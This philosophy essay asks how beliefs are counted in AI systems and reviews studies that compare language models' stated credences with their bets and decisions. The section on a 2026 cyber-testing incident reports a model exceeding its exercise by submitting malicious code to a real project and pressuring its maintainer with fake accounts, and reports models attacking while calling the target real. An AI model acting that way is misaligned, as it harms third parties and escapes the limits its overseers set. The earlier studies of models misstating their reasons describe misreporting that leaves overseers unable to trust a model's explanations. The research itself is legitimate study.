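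These rules require much less than logical closure. Mandy, the criminology student, could know the murder figure for Detroit without a matching view about Michigan, because neither question is part of the other. When she thinks about Detroit and Michigan together, she forms a view on a larger question that has both as parts, and the rules then require her two figures to be consistent. She can now use what she knew about Detroit to answer questions about Michigan, without having learned any new facts about murders.

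Hoek thinks that in many deductions, the thinker makes progress by asking a new question. Suppose Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a survey by Toplak and Stanovich, 86% of people said there wasn't enough information to tell. It helps to ask whether Kate is married. If she is, Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at George, who is married. The answer is yes either way, so the thinker can reach it without knowing whether Kate is married.

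Something similar may have happened in Andrews and Sarkar's tests of stock forecasts, where GPT-OSS-120B's answers became almost perfectly coherent when all 14 questions were in one prompt. Each question is part of the bigger question of which of the four ranges the return will land in. Perhaps the long prompt led the model to form a view on that bigger question, although the model may just have made its later answers match its earlier ones.

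Hoek also sketches an extension to credences. We can describe an agent as having coherent credences about a question if no set of bets on that question alone can guarantee it a loss. An agent with credences of 70% in rain and 45% in a dry day fails this test, because both bets depend on whether it will rain. Gemini-2.5-Pro's conflicting figures for Donbass answer different questions, one about 70% of the region and one about 75%, so they are compatible with the theory as long as the model has no view on the exact share.

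This differs from dividing beliefs into fragments, because answers to different questions can overlap. Someone's views on the capitals of Europe and the capitals of Asia must agree about Turkey and Russia, so correcting a mistake about Turkey changes both. Hoek also objects that in Elga and Rayo's theory the conditions that activate a belief are independent of what the belief is about. When we see someone calmly drinking tea, we infer that they don't believe it is poisoned, but we couldn't safely infer this if people often failed to act on their beliefs. The objection is less serious for an access table with only a few broad rows, since such a table also gives firm predictions.

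### Knowing the code but not that it is prime

Kipper and colleagues show a problem with the parthood rule using the example of Chip, who immediately says "107" when a bank teller asks for his card's code but has never worked out whether 107 is prime. Any complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so the question about primes is part of the question about the code. The rule therefore implies that Chip believes the code is prime. By the same reasoning, it implies that he believes every other mathematical fact about 107, such as that it is the 28th prime.

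The problem also arises with Chip's choices. A bet that the code is prime raises the question "What is the code?", because the number determines whether the bet pays. If Chip refuses the bet, he lacks the disposition that goes with believing that the code is 107, as an answer to that question. Under the theory, this belief then can't explain why he said "107" to the teller.

He might instead believe it as an answer to the smaller question "Is the code 107?" That question has only two cells, and whether the code is prime isn't part of it. But the smaller question can't explain his answer to the teller either. "108" is the right reply in some worlds where the code isn't 107 and the wrong one in others, so the teller's request doesn't raise the smaller question.

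Hoek doesn't seem to have published a reply, but his chapter on minimal rationality, written in 2019, suggests one. He says that "acquiring beliefs with many parts is hard", because it requires acquiring beliefs about all the parts. He could therefore deny that Chip has fully answered the question about his code. Kipper and colleagues respond that hardly anyone would then have a belief about a date or a murder rate, since every such fact has consequences that people haven't noticed. They seem right, because the theory is supposed to explain ordinary behaviour like Chip's answer to the teller, and the reply removes the belief that would explain it.

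A different repair is to say that a decision raises only the coarsest question that settles its payoffs. The bet on a prime would then raise only "Is the code prime?", and Chip could refuse it. However, Abby could also believe that it was 5 July and fail to act as if it were July. Kipper and colleagues make a similar point against dropping the rules altogether. Without the rules, a set of beliefs could be any collection of questions and answers, and changing one answer need not affect any of the others.

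In *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes*, Teague finds a similar problem with wondering. Someone can wonder where their keys are without considering whether the keys are in their pocket, although the second question is part of the first. So people can overlook parts of the questions they are asking, as well as consequences of the answers they believe.

Even without the two rules, the theory can't distinguish beliefs that give the same answer to the same question. "Is the code a three-digit prime?" and "Is the code among 101, 103, 107 and so on?" divide the possible worlds in the same way, so they are one question. So are "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will tomorrow be dry?" The model that hired a marquee only when the prompt mentioned rain faced the same decision every time, so Hoek's theory can't explain its choices by separate beliefs about rain and dryness.

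Kipper and colleagues conclude that doubts about words couldn't rescue the theory. Suppose Chip thinks a prime number would be more secure and is deciding whether to change his code. He cares whether 107 is prime, not whether an English sentence is true, so his decision doesn't raise a question about language. Adding impossible worlds wouldn't help either. If there were a world where it was 5 July but not July, the month question would no longer be part of the date question, and the theory would lose the connections that made it attractive.

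### The first six digits

The conjunction rule causes a problem for Hoek's own example. With one step added to link it to the question he uses, the argument from Kipper and colleagues goes like this:

1. Juliet believes that Romeo's number ends in 6300, as an answer to "Whose number ends in 6300?"
2. Whether Romeo's number ends in 6300 is part of that question, so she also answers yes to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?"
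3. This yes-or-no question is also part of "What is Romeo's number?"
4. Juliet dials 212-529 in the booth, so she has a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?"
5. By the conjunction rule, her partial answer must include the 6300, so she believes that the number is 212-529-6300.

She should therefore be able to finish dialling, but the example depends on her not being able to.

A defender could reject step 4 and say that Juliet has a view on the first six digits but none on the whole number. Hoek does treat forming a view on a question as an achievement that takes more than understanding the question. But the six digits are useful to Juliet only as the start of the right number, and whether a call gets through depends on all ten. The decision about what to dial therefore raises the question about the whole number, by Hoek's definition.

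It may be better to give up the conjunction rule. Kipper and colleagues point out that Hoek's proof of it relies on the questionable assumption that an agent who picks an option offered alone will still pick it when it comes with a side bet. Hoek might therefore be able to drop the rule and keep his principle about belief and action. But he also uses the rule to explain how thinking about Detroit and Michigan together corrects Mandy's figures, so he would need another explanation for that.

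### Belief as the use of an algorithm

Kipper and colleagues also think the principle connects belief and action too rigidly, because it requires an agent to act on a belief in *every* decision that raises the right question. But the question can stay the same while Juliet's ability to act on her belief changes. She might be able to tell a friend Romeo's number but not dial it, or she might normally remember it but forget it when she panics or when loud music is playing.

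They compare beliefs to a match's disposition to light when struck. A match won't light without oxygen, but it is still flammable, because flammability concerns what happens in normal conditions. Beliefs may also concern what happens in normal conditions, and so allow exceptions. Hoek might object that these exceptions make beliefs useless for prediction, but we make plenty of good predictions about matches despite similar exceptions.

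The size of a question is also a poor guide to how hard it is to answer. Murillo Vargas (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, argues that questions help keep thinking manageable, since working out whether it is raining means considering two possibilities instead of every way the world could be. But Kipper and colleagues give an example of a smaller question that is harder to answer. Whether a chess position contains a forced checkmate is a yes-or-no question, which takes one bit to answer, while describing the position takes about 133 bits. Yet a player can see the position at a glance and may run out of time looking for the checkmate.

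Their alternative therefore uses *algorithms*, which are step-by-step methods for turning an input into an output. To believe something is to be disposed to use an algorithm that outputs acting on it in the normal circumstances for that belief. If $\alpha(O,t)$ is what the algorithm picks from a set of options $O$ within a time limit $t$, an agent believes $\varphi$ if, in every normal circumstance for $\varphi$,

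$$\alpha(O,t) \neq a \quad \text{whenever some } b \in O \text{ weakly dominates } a \text{ given } \varphi$$

Option $b$ weakly dominates option $a$ given $\varphi$ if, when $\varphi$ is correct, $b$ is never worse than $a$ and is sometimes better. Here $\varphi$ can include facts from the context, such as that the bank teller is honest.

On this theory, one belief guarantees another only if its information includes the other's information and its normal circumstances include the other's. The normal circumstances for believing that the code is 107 might include a teller asking for it, while those for believing that it is prime might include someone asking "Is it prime?" and waiting five seconds. Chip has a fast enough method only for the teller's question, so he believes that the code is 107 but not that it is prime.

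Algorithms also explain why beliefs often come in groups. To find out whether 294 is divisible by 6, most people check whether it is divisible by 2 and by 3. Someone who uses this method and believes that 294 is divisible by 6 will also believe that it is divisible by 2. But Kipper and colleagues note that someone who had memorised the multiples of 6 could have the first belief without the second. A language model might be in either position, depending on whether it calculates the answer or recalls it from its training text.

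The theory is less developed than Hoek's. Kipper and colleagues describe their suggestions as tentative and leave open how to extend them from full belief to credences. Like an access table, the theory can fit almost any pattern of choices if an observer decides which circumstances count as normal after seeing what the agent does.

### A fact that works in one direction

These theories differ on cases of the reversal curse. For example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, but be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

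| Theory | What the model believes |
|---|---|
| Stalnaker, without fragments | There is one belief and the model has it, so its failure needs another explanation |
| Elga and Rayo | There is one proposition, available when the prompt names the band but not when it names the club |
| Hoek | There are two beliefs, which answer different questions, and the model has one of them |
| Kipper and colleagues | There are two beliefs with the same content and different normal circumstances, and the model has one of them |

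Hoek's theory and the algorithm theory give the same count, but Hoek's allows fewer ways for the model to fail. "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which bands played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" both contain, as a part, the question of whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk. By the parthood rule, the model answers yes to that part. By the conjunction rule, any view it has on which bands played their first gig there must then include Oasis. So it can fail on the reverse question only by having no view on it.

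A researcher could test this by asking the model to guess the band in several hundred new conversations. If its wrong guesses range from Abba to Metallica, it may well have no view. If they are nearly all Manchester bands of the right period, such as the Stone Roses, the model seems to have a partial answer. It is then like Juliet, who has the first six digits but not the last four, and Hoek's theory wrongly predicts that it will say "Oasis". The algorithm theory can explain this result, since a method can produce the city and the period from the club without producing the name.

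In tests by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 apparently failed completely to reverse invented facts, which fits Hoek's theory. But the model had little to base a partial answer on, so real facts would make a better test.

Multiple-choice questions are of limited use here. Kipper and colleagues mention that Chip might pick out his code from a list that includes "none of the above" but be unable to write it in a blank space. They take this to show that the presentation of a question matters as well as the question itself. But by Hoek's definition, choosing from a list raises a smaller question than filling in a blank, because the person choosing doesn't have to distinguish between numbers that aren't on the list. Teague likewise treats "Are cicadas making that loud noise?" and "What is making that loud noise?" as different questions, and thinks someone could know the answer to only one of them.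 The multiple-choice result from Calderon and colleagues therefore fits both theories. It would count against Hoek's conjunction rule only if the same models also had partial answers to the open questions.

Giving a model time to reason doesn't clearly distinguish the theories either. When reasoning narrows the gap between the two directions, as it did for GPT-5, Hoek can say that the reasoning gave the model new beliefs, while Kipper and colleagues can say that the model already had them, if the normal circumstances include enough time to think.

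A more informative test would keep the question and the time limit fixed and change something irrelevant, such as by adding ten pages of unrelated text before the question, as a counterpart to the loud music. The possible replies and their payoffs would stay the same, so Hoek's principle implies that a model with the belief would still act on it. Under the algorithm theory, the model could do worse if long prompts fall outside the normal circumstances for the belief. For the test to be fair, the researcher would have to choose those circumstances in advance, such as prompts of under 100 words with no distracting text, and then check whether the model reliably acts on the belief in new prompts of that kind.

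## Do AI systems choose as their stated beliefs imply?

All the theories of belief discussed so far depend on what a system would choose, so it matters how closely a model's choices follow its statements. Since 2025, researchers have studied this by asking a model how likely something is and separately giving it a choice that depends on the answer. An early study found large mismatches, while later studies found mostly small ones in the best models. The models improved in between, but the studies also used different standards for what counts as a match.

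### Betting against their own forecasts

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had seven models bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have a revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They got each model's probability either as a written number or from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". They then told the model the market's probability and asked how much of $100 it would bet, and on which side.

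The best bet depends on what the bettor wants, so the prompt specified a utility function. If utility is proportional to money, a model should bet all $100 on whichever side it thinks is underpriced. If utility is the logarithm of money, so that every doubling is worth the same, the best share of its money to bet on "Yes" is

$$f = \frac{p - m}{1 - m}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $m$ is the market's, which must be lower. A model that says 60% when the market says 45% should bet 0.15/0.55 of its money, or about $27.

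No model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability more than 79% of the time, whichever utility function and measure of probability the researchers used. The GPT models often bet against their stated probabilities more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models would have been closer to the best bets if they had bet nothing.

However, a model's bets under the two utility functions usually went in the same direction, with a correlation of around 85–90%. Most of the models could also bet correctly in a simple case. When the event was a fair coin toss and the market gave heads a 25% or 75% chance, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount, and only Gemma ever picked the wrong side.

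The market's probability appeared only in the betting prompt, so the models had more information when they bet than when they forecast. A sensible forecaster would take it into account, so a mismatch between forecasts and bets doesn't by itself show that the models have a separate set of beliefs behind each. But the extra information can't fully explain the mismatch. If a model forecasts 60%, is shown a market probability of 45% and settles on 50%, it should still bet on "Yes", only less. That smaller bet would also be closer to the best bet for 60% than no bet would be.

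Other features of the prompt may have mattered more. It told the model to form its own estimate, described the market as "inefficient", and required a bet. If the model's original forecast was close to the market's figure, a new estimate could easily fall on the other side of it. The only worked bet in the published example of the prompt is also on "Yes". If this nudged models towards "Yes", their bets would agree with each other and often contradict their forecasts, which is what happened. A fairer test would show the market's figure in both prompts, along with a worked bet for each side.

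Pal and colleagues also looked at whether models stick to an answer when a user challenges it. They scored each model from −1 to +1, where +1 means that higher confidence always goes with sticking to answers more often. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. So the GPT models' confidence did guide some of their behaviour, even though their bets often went against their forecasts.

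### Could a sensible agent hold the stated belief?

A model might also bet badly because it doesn't adopt the utility function in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether *any* roughly rational agent, whatever it values, could hold the stated probabilities and make the same decisions.

Their agent doesn't have to pick the best option every time. It chooses a probability $q_a$ for each action $a$ so as to maximise

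$$\sum_a q_a\,EU(a) - C(q)$$

where $EU(a)$ is the action's expected utility and $C(q)$ is a cost that can stand for randomness, caution or a pull towards some default. With one common choice of $C$, the agent picks actions in the way that a language model samples tokens, with expected utilities in place of the scores. The theory therefore allows for a lot of sloppiness.

It still has two testable consequences. One is that the stated probability should reflect everything the agent knows about the outcome and uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients and rules it out in the other 60. If it had no information beyond the 30% estimate, about 30% of each group should be ill. If instead 24 of the 40 and only 6 of the 60 are ill, its decisions reflect information that its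 stated probabilities left out.

The other consequence is that, as the stated probability rises, the model should move towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. The models in this study could diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. The researchers checked whether any set of values would make the decisions shift in a consistent direction, without assuming an order for the three actions.

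They don't let the value of an action depend on the description that the model reads. If they did, an agent with no opinion about who is ill could match all the model's decisions. It would only need to value diagnosing the 62-year-old with the abnormal heart trace, ruling out disease in the 40-year-old with the normal one, and so on through the list.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in young patients. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers asked the models for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

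In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information that the reports lacked. To measure how much, the researchers trained a program to predict the true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as a second input. On average, adding the decision reduced the program's error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. Among the tasks, heart disease had the largest average reduction, at 16%. Decisions clearly shifted in the right way in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to do so only for Llama on fever. The other six results were compatible with decisions not shifting over part of the range.

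A small failure of the information test is weak evidence that a model has two beliefs. Suppose a model estimates the same probability from a patient's record in two conversations and gets 25% in one and 35% in the other. If it reports the first figure and acts on the second, its decision can reflect something in the record that its report missed. Rounding the reported figure could also leave out information that the decision reflects, but a doctor who rounds 27% to 30% doesn't have two beliefs about the patient.

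Passing both tests doesn't prove a match either, because, as Yamin and colleagues admit, a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. For example, a model might always halve its credence before reporting it, and diagnose a disease whenever its real credence is above 40%. To an observer, it would look like an honest model that diagnoses above 20% because it puts a high weight on not missing a case. As with Ann and Beth, different beliefs and values would lead to the same choices. This kind of misreporting matters less for telling beliefs apart, because two different credences are still different after halving.

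### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden number from a model's answers instead of treating any single answer as the belief. They did this with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model used a patient's details to judge whether they had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would score higher.

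For each case, the researchers asked for a probability, two multiple-choice judgements of how likely the event was, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions formed four sets of three equivalent choices. In one set, for example, the researchers first told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In the second prompt, they said that missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless screening. In the third, they offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Anyone who wants the best average result should act in all three when the probability is above 10%, because at 10% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1).

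If $z$ is the hidden number for a case, the chance that the model says yes to decision $j$ is given by

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for each prompt, estimated from many cases. Together they set a threshold, the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. The constant $\beta_j$ also determines how sharply its answers change there. With a threshold of 10% and a $\beta_j$ of 1, a model with $z = 0.3$ answers yes about 79% of the time. If $\beta_j$ is 4, it answers yes more than 99% of the time. The written probability is assumed to vary randomly around $z$ itself.

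The researchers then inferred $z$ for new cases from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and did the reverse. One measure was how often the predictions correctly ranked two cases that the model had treated differently. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions for the highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. For the best models, the predictions were still accurate when the researchers left a whole domain and a whole type of prompt out of the fitting. A single written probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

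Weaker models were harder to predict, and their thresholds depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

This suggests a simple explanation for the refused bet on rain. If a model's threshold for even bets is 75%, it will refuse when its credence is 0.70 and accept when it is 0.80. Over a hundred days, its bets would rise and fall with its forecasts, even though it refused some bets that the forecasts favoured. We would not need a second belief about rain to explain the refusals. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such a threshold is irrational, because it could reflect a dislike of risk.

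### Looking for a second number

The one-number model can serve as a test of whether beliefs are distinct. If an AI system had one belief about kidney disease behind its reports and another behind its decisions, a number inferred from some of its reports would predict its other reports well but its decisions badly. A version of the model with two numbers per case, where decisions could depend on both, would predict better.

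Smolin and Wilder tried such a version for all nine models in all three domains, predicting each answer from the other 15. The second number made no detectable difference to the predictions. Allowing more complicated relationships between the number and the answers didn't improve them either. This is good evidence against the idea that a capable model generally has one belief for talking and another for deciding, at least in tasks like these.

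A weakness of the test is that every answer about a patient is based on the same patient record. Suppose one doctor reported the probabilities and a colleague with similar training made the screening decisions. Both would worry about the 80-year-old with diabetes and not about the healthy 25-year-old, so one number per patient might predict both doctors' answers quite well, even though their beliefs are separate. Two states in one model could similarly agree because they respond to the same evidence, and small differences between them would be hard to see if most of the cases were easy.

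The experiment also covers only one yes-or-no question at a time, in nearly the same words throughout. Nobody asked about a patient's disease in two ways that differ as "it will rain" and "it won't be dry" do, so the experiment can't show whether beliefs like these are distinct. Nor can it show whether a model that gives the right credence to "the code is 107" also gives the right credence to "the code is prime".

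The method could be extended to test whether two stated beliefs are distinct. The model in the earlier example gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" and a 10% chance that the toll would "reach four figures". From a single conflict, we couldn't tell whether it had two beliefs or just reacted to the wording. But researchers could ask about 500 conflicts, using each phrase to request both a forecast and a decision, such as how much medical aid to send. If "four figures" always raised the answers by about the same amount, one number per conflict, plus a constant for the wording, would fit them. Two numbers per conflict would fit better if the gap varied between conflicts and a high forecast for "four figures" also predicted a large order of aid under that phrase but not under the other. This still assumes that the wording has a roughly constant effect, which is a much weaker assumption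 than we needed for one pair of answers.

### Answers that share their reasoning

The experiment on separate stretches of reasoning helps with the problem of the two doctors. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in the probabilities that Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 gave for a case depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded them. The prompt for the reasoning didn't ask for a number, so that the models wouldn't just repeat it.

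They then took 30 cases in each domain, had the models reason about each one 20 times, and asked all 16 questions each time. Predictions of decisions from probability reports, or the reverse, were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both came after the same reasoning. Reports made after different reasoning still had some predictive value. That agreement could come from similar training and the same evidence, as it does for the two doctors, but the extra agreement must come from the shared reasoning.

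So at least part of what guides these models' choices forms during a conversation. If a model focuses on how quiet Jamie has been in one run of a Werewolf game and on how helpful Jamie was in another, the two instances may end up with different credences that Jamie is a werewolf, and each may act on its own credence. Comparing one instance's stated credence with the other's vote would then make the model look more inconsistent than either instance is.

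The credence may exist only in the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning ends with "Jamie is fairly unlikely to be a werewolf", both the report and the vote could rely on that sentence. This doesn't seem to matter much for a test based on choices, since the sentence would function as a belief. But it does mean that the result may not apply to answers a model gives without reasoning first.

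### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in more than their models:

| Study | Strongest models | What it treats as the belief | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One stated probability | The bet that this figure favours at the market's odds |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | One stated probability | Some set of values that would explain the decisions |
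| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | A number inferred from several answers | Accurate predictions, with a separate threshold for each prompt |

Better models probably explain part of the difference. In Smolin and Wilder's study, where every model faced the same prompts, accuracy rose with general ability. The weakest models in the betting study were also small and old, and Gemma couldn't even bet correctly on a coin. But a lack of general ability can't explain why GPT-4o bet perfectly on the coin and badly on the forecasts.

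Whether a model's choices match its stated beliefs can depend heavily on the standard used. Suppose a model bets on "Yes" only when its stated probability is at least 20 points above the market price, and otherwise bets on "No". If the market price is 45% and its stated probability is 60%, it would bet on "No", and the betting study would count this as a contradiction. Smolin and Wilder's method would find a threshold of 65% and predict the bet correctly. Both results would be right, because the model doesn't bet as its stated belief implies under the utility function it was given, but one belief is still enough to explain its bets.

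Noise also affects the tests differently. A stated figure that varies by five points between conversations can easily cross the market's price and change which bet counts as correct. Noise can also make a report leave out some of the information behind a decision. Inferring a number from several answers averages out some of this variation. Smolin and Wilder applied a version of the information test to their inferred numbers and found failures below 5% on a relative scale for the highly capable models. The medical study used a different scale, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but both studies found only small failures in strong models.

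The one-number approach seems most useful for deciding whether beliefs are distinct, because a fixed bias in how a model reports or bets isn't a second belief. Developers who need a model to follow instructions about risk should care more about the stricter standard.

### Stated reasons

A model can also state beliefs about its own choices, such as "I chose this drug because it is safer". Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared such statements with the pattern of the models' choices. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. In one task, each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to it. The model had to choose the drug that would give patients the best outcome over five years, then name the attribute that mattered most. Other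 tasks used policies and software.

The researchers used 400 pairs of options per task to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two on durability, and drug B is two levels better on safety. A's advantage over B is 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, so the model should usually choose A, and efficacy contributed most to that choice. If the model says it chose A for its durability, its stated reason doesn't match the one inferred from the weights.

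On new pairs, the weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the models named the inferred attribute as the most important only 61.0% of the time. Part of the mismatch comes from near ties, where the top two attributes matter almost equally. The named and inferred attributes differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap.

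Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the model's stated reason differed from the inferred one. Removing the information about the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The inferred reasons therefore seem to explain the model's choices better than the stated ones, although the stated ones weren't irrelevant.

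Longer explanations can be unreliable too. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents that contradicted known facts, under different instructions about how far to trust them. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two sets of instructions. The reasoning for these opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching answers. For example, one document falsely claimed that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about him under both sets of instructions, but partly accepted the claim under one and rejected it under the other. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

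A model that gives a wrong reason for its choice could still have consistent beliefs about the drugs and be mistaken only about how it chose, as people often are. The inferred weights are also ambiguous. A model may give efficacy a large weight because it believes efficacy does most for patients over five years, or because it favours effective drugs whatever the goal. Changing the goal in the prompt to avoiding side effects would help distinguish these explanations, since only a model that was using its beliefs about outcomes should change its weights.

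### Attacking a target it calls real

The same ambiguity appears in a more serious case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the attack caused no real-world harm.

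During the attack, the model referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a belief explained what the model did. The researchers replaced the record of its work, up to just before it submitted the code, with a summary of the kind agents use to save space in long tasks. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Some copies of the model continued the task in a simulation without internet access, while the researchers asked others directly about the maintainer and the rules.

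After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was against the rules. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The newer Opus 5.5 did not, though this may be partly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment.

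The model may have one belief for answering questions and another for acting, but its motives could also explain the attack. Suppose finishing the task adds 1 to the model's utility and harming a real person subtracts 10. It should then attack only if its credence that the maintainer is real is below 0.1. If its stated credence is 0.95 and it attacks anyway, its credence while working may be below 0.1. The same attack would also make sense if its credence is 0.95 in both settings and harming a real person subtracts less than about 1.05 while it is working.

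While it works, the model may also never consider whether the maintainer is real. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Hoek's theory doesn't settle whether the belief should have guided the attack. On that theory, a decision raises the question of whether the maintainer is real only if the answer affects how good the options are, and it might not for an agent that doesn't mind harming people.

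The model's reasoning is some evidence that it held a different belief while working. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, but for bad reasons. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. They think the model may have engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion makes its plan acceptable. If so, the motive helped to produce the belief, and we can't treat the two as independent causes of the attack.

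Other details don't settle the matter. The drop to three attacks in 25 suggests that the model was using the summary, but an instruction not to attack gives the model a reason to stop whether or not the maintainer is real. The maintainer was in fact simulated in the follow-up experiments, and a model that suspected this might answer questions as though the story were true and still attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it was too aware of the simulation.

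To separate belief from motive, researchers could keep the edited summary and change the task. Suppose the model needs someone to explain an old piece of code, and only a real maintainer could do it. If it writes to the maintainer and waits for a reply, it is acting as though the maintainer is real, and its motives would better explain its attacks under the same summary. If it thinks nobody is there and so doesn't write, that belief would better explain the attacks. If it treats the maintainer as real or simulated depending on which suits its task, that would support the theory of motivated reasoning.

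## When behaviour matches but the inner states differ

The follow-up experiments on Mythos 5 were all simulations. A model that believed the maintainer was a real person and a model that suspected a simulation could therefore have attacked in the same runs. The model that suspected a simulation might have stopped on a live project if it had convincing evidence that the project was live.

This would be an *untested difference*, where two systems behave alike in every test anybody runs but would behave differently in some other situation. Untested differences make beliefs hard to identify in practice, but they don't count against the criterion, because it covers every possible situation, including untested ones.

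A *purely internal difference* would be more serious. Two systems differ in this way if they behave alike in every possible situation but work differently inside. If that difference alone could give them different beliefs, a system's dispositions wouldn't determine what it believes, and two beliefs might be distinct even though no possible behaviour could separate them.

Purely internal differences are harder to find than one might expect. Suppose one calculator has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, and another works out each product. They agree on all 144 entries, but only the second can do 13 × 17, so they differ in behaviour that testing those entries would miss. Now compare a calculator that uses long multiplication with one that uses repeated addition, finding 13 × 17 by adding up thirteen 17s. They agree on every product, but repeated addition gets very slow for large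 numbers, so these two also differ in behaviour if speed counts as behaviour.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Representationalism is the main rival to the dispositional theories. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on this view, believing that it will rain requires an internal state that represents rain and plays the right causal role in the system. Interpretationists think a system's kind of internal states isn't directly relevant to whether it has a belief.

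Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that judging whether a system is intelligent requires looking at how it works inside. He imagines that programmers store in a machine every sensible conversation that could fit into a certain length of time, say an hour. Each time somebody types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It could converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, two systems could converse in the same way although only one of them had beliefs.

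A dispositionalist can point out that the machine has nothing to say after an hour, while a person can carry on, so their behaviour differs in a way that was not tested. Block could make the machine's table longer, but it is already too large to build. If a person could type any of 1,000 sensible sentences at each of 20 turns, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. No real language model works like this. Block can fairly reply that his machine only has to be possible, since the criterion also counts situations that never arise.

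Dispositionalists who count dispositions to think and feel, as Schwitzgebel does, can agree with Block, because the machine has no disposition to feel or imagine anything. Those who count only outward behaviour must either accept that a long enough lookup table would have beliefs or add a condition about how a believer works internally.

Requiring a believer to have the right kind of internal workings would not weaken the criterion much. Block's case concerns whether a system has beliefs at all, so we could accept this requirement and still use a believer's dispositions to count its beliefs. To refute the criterion, representationalists need an example of one believer with two beliefs whose difference could never affect what it does.

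Finding two stored states doesn't show that a system has two beliefs. Suppose a robot stores "it will rain" in two files that always change together, and reads the second only if the first is missing. Deleting either file wouldn't change what the robot does. Most people would say it has one belief, with a backup copy.

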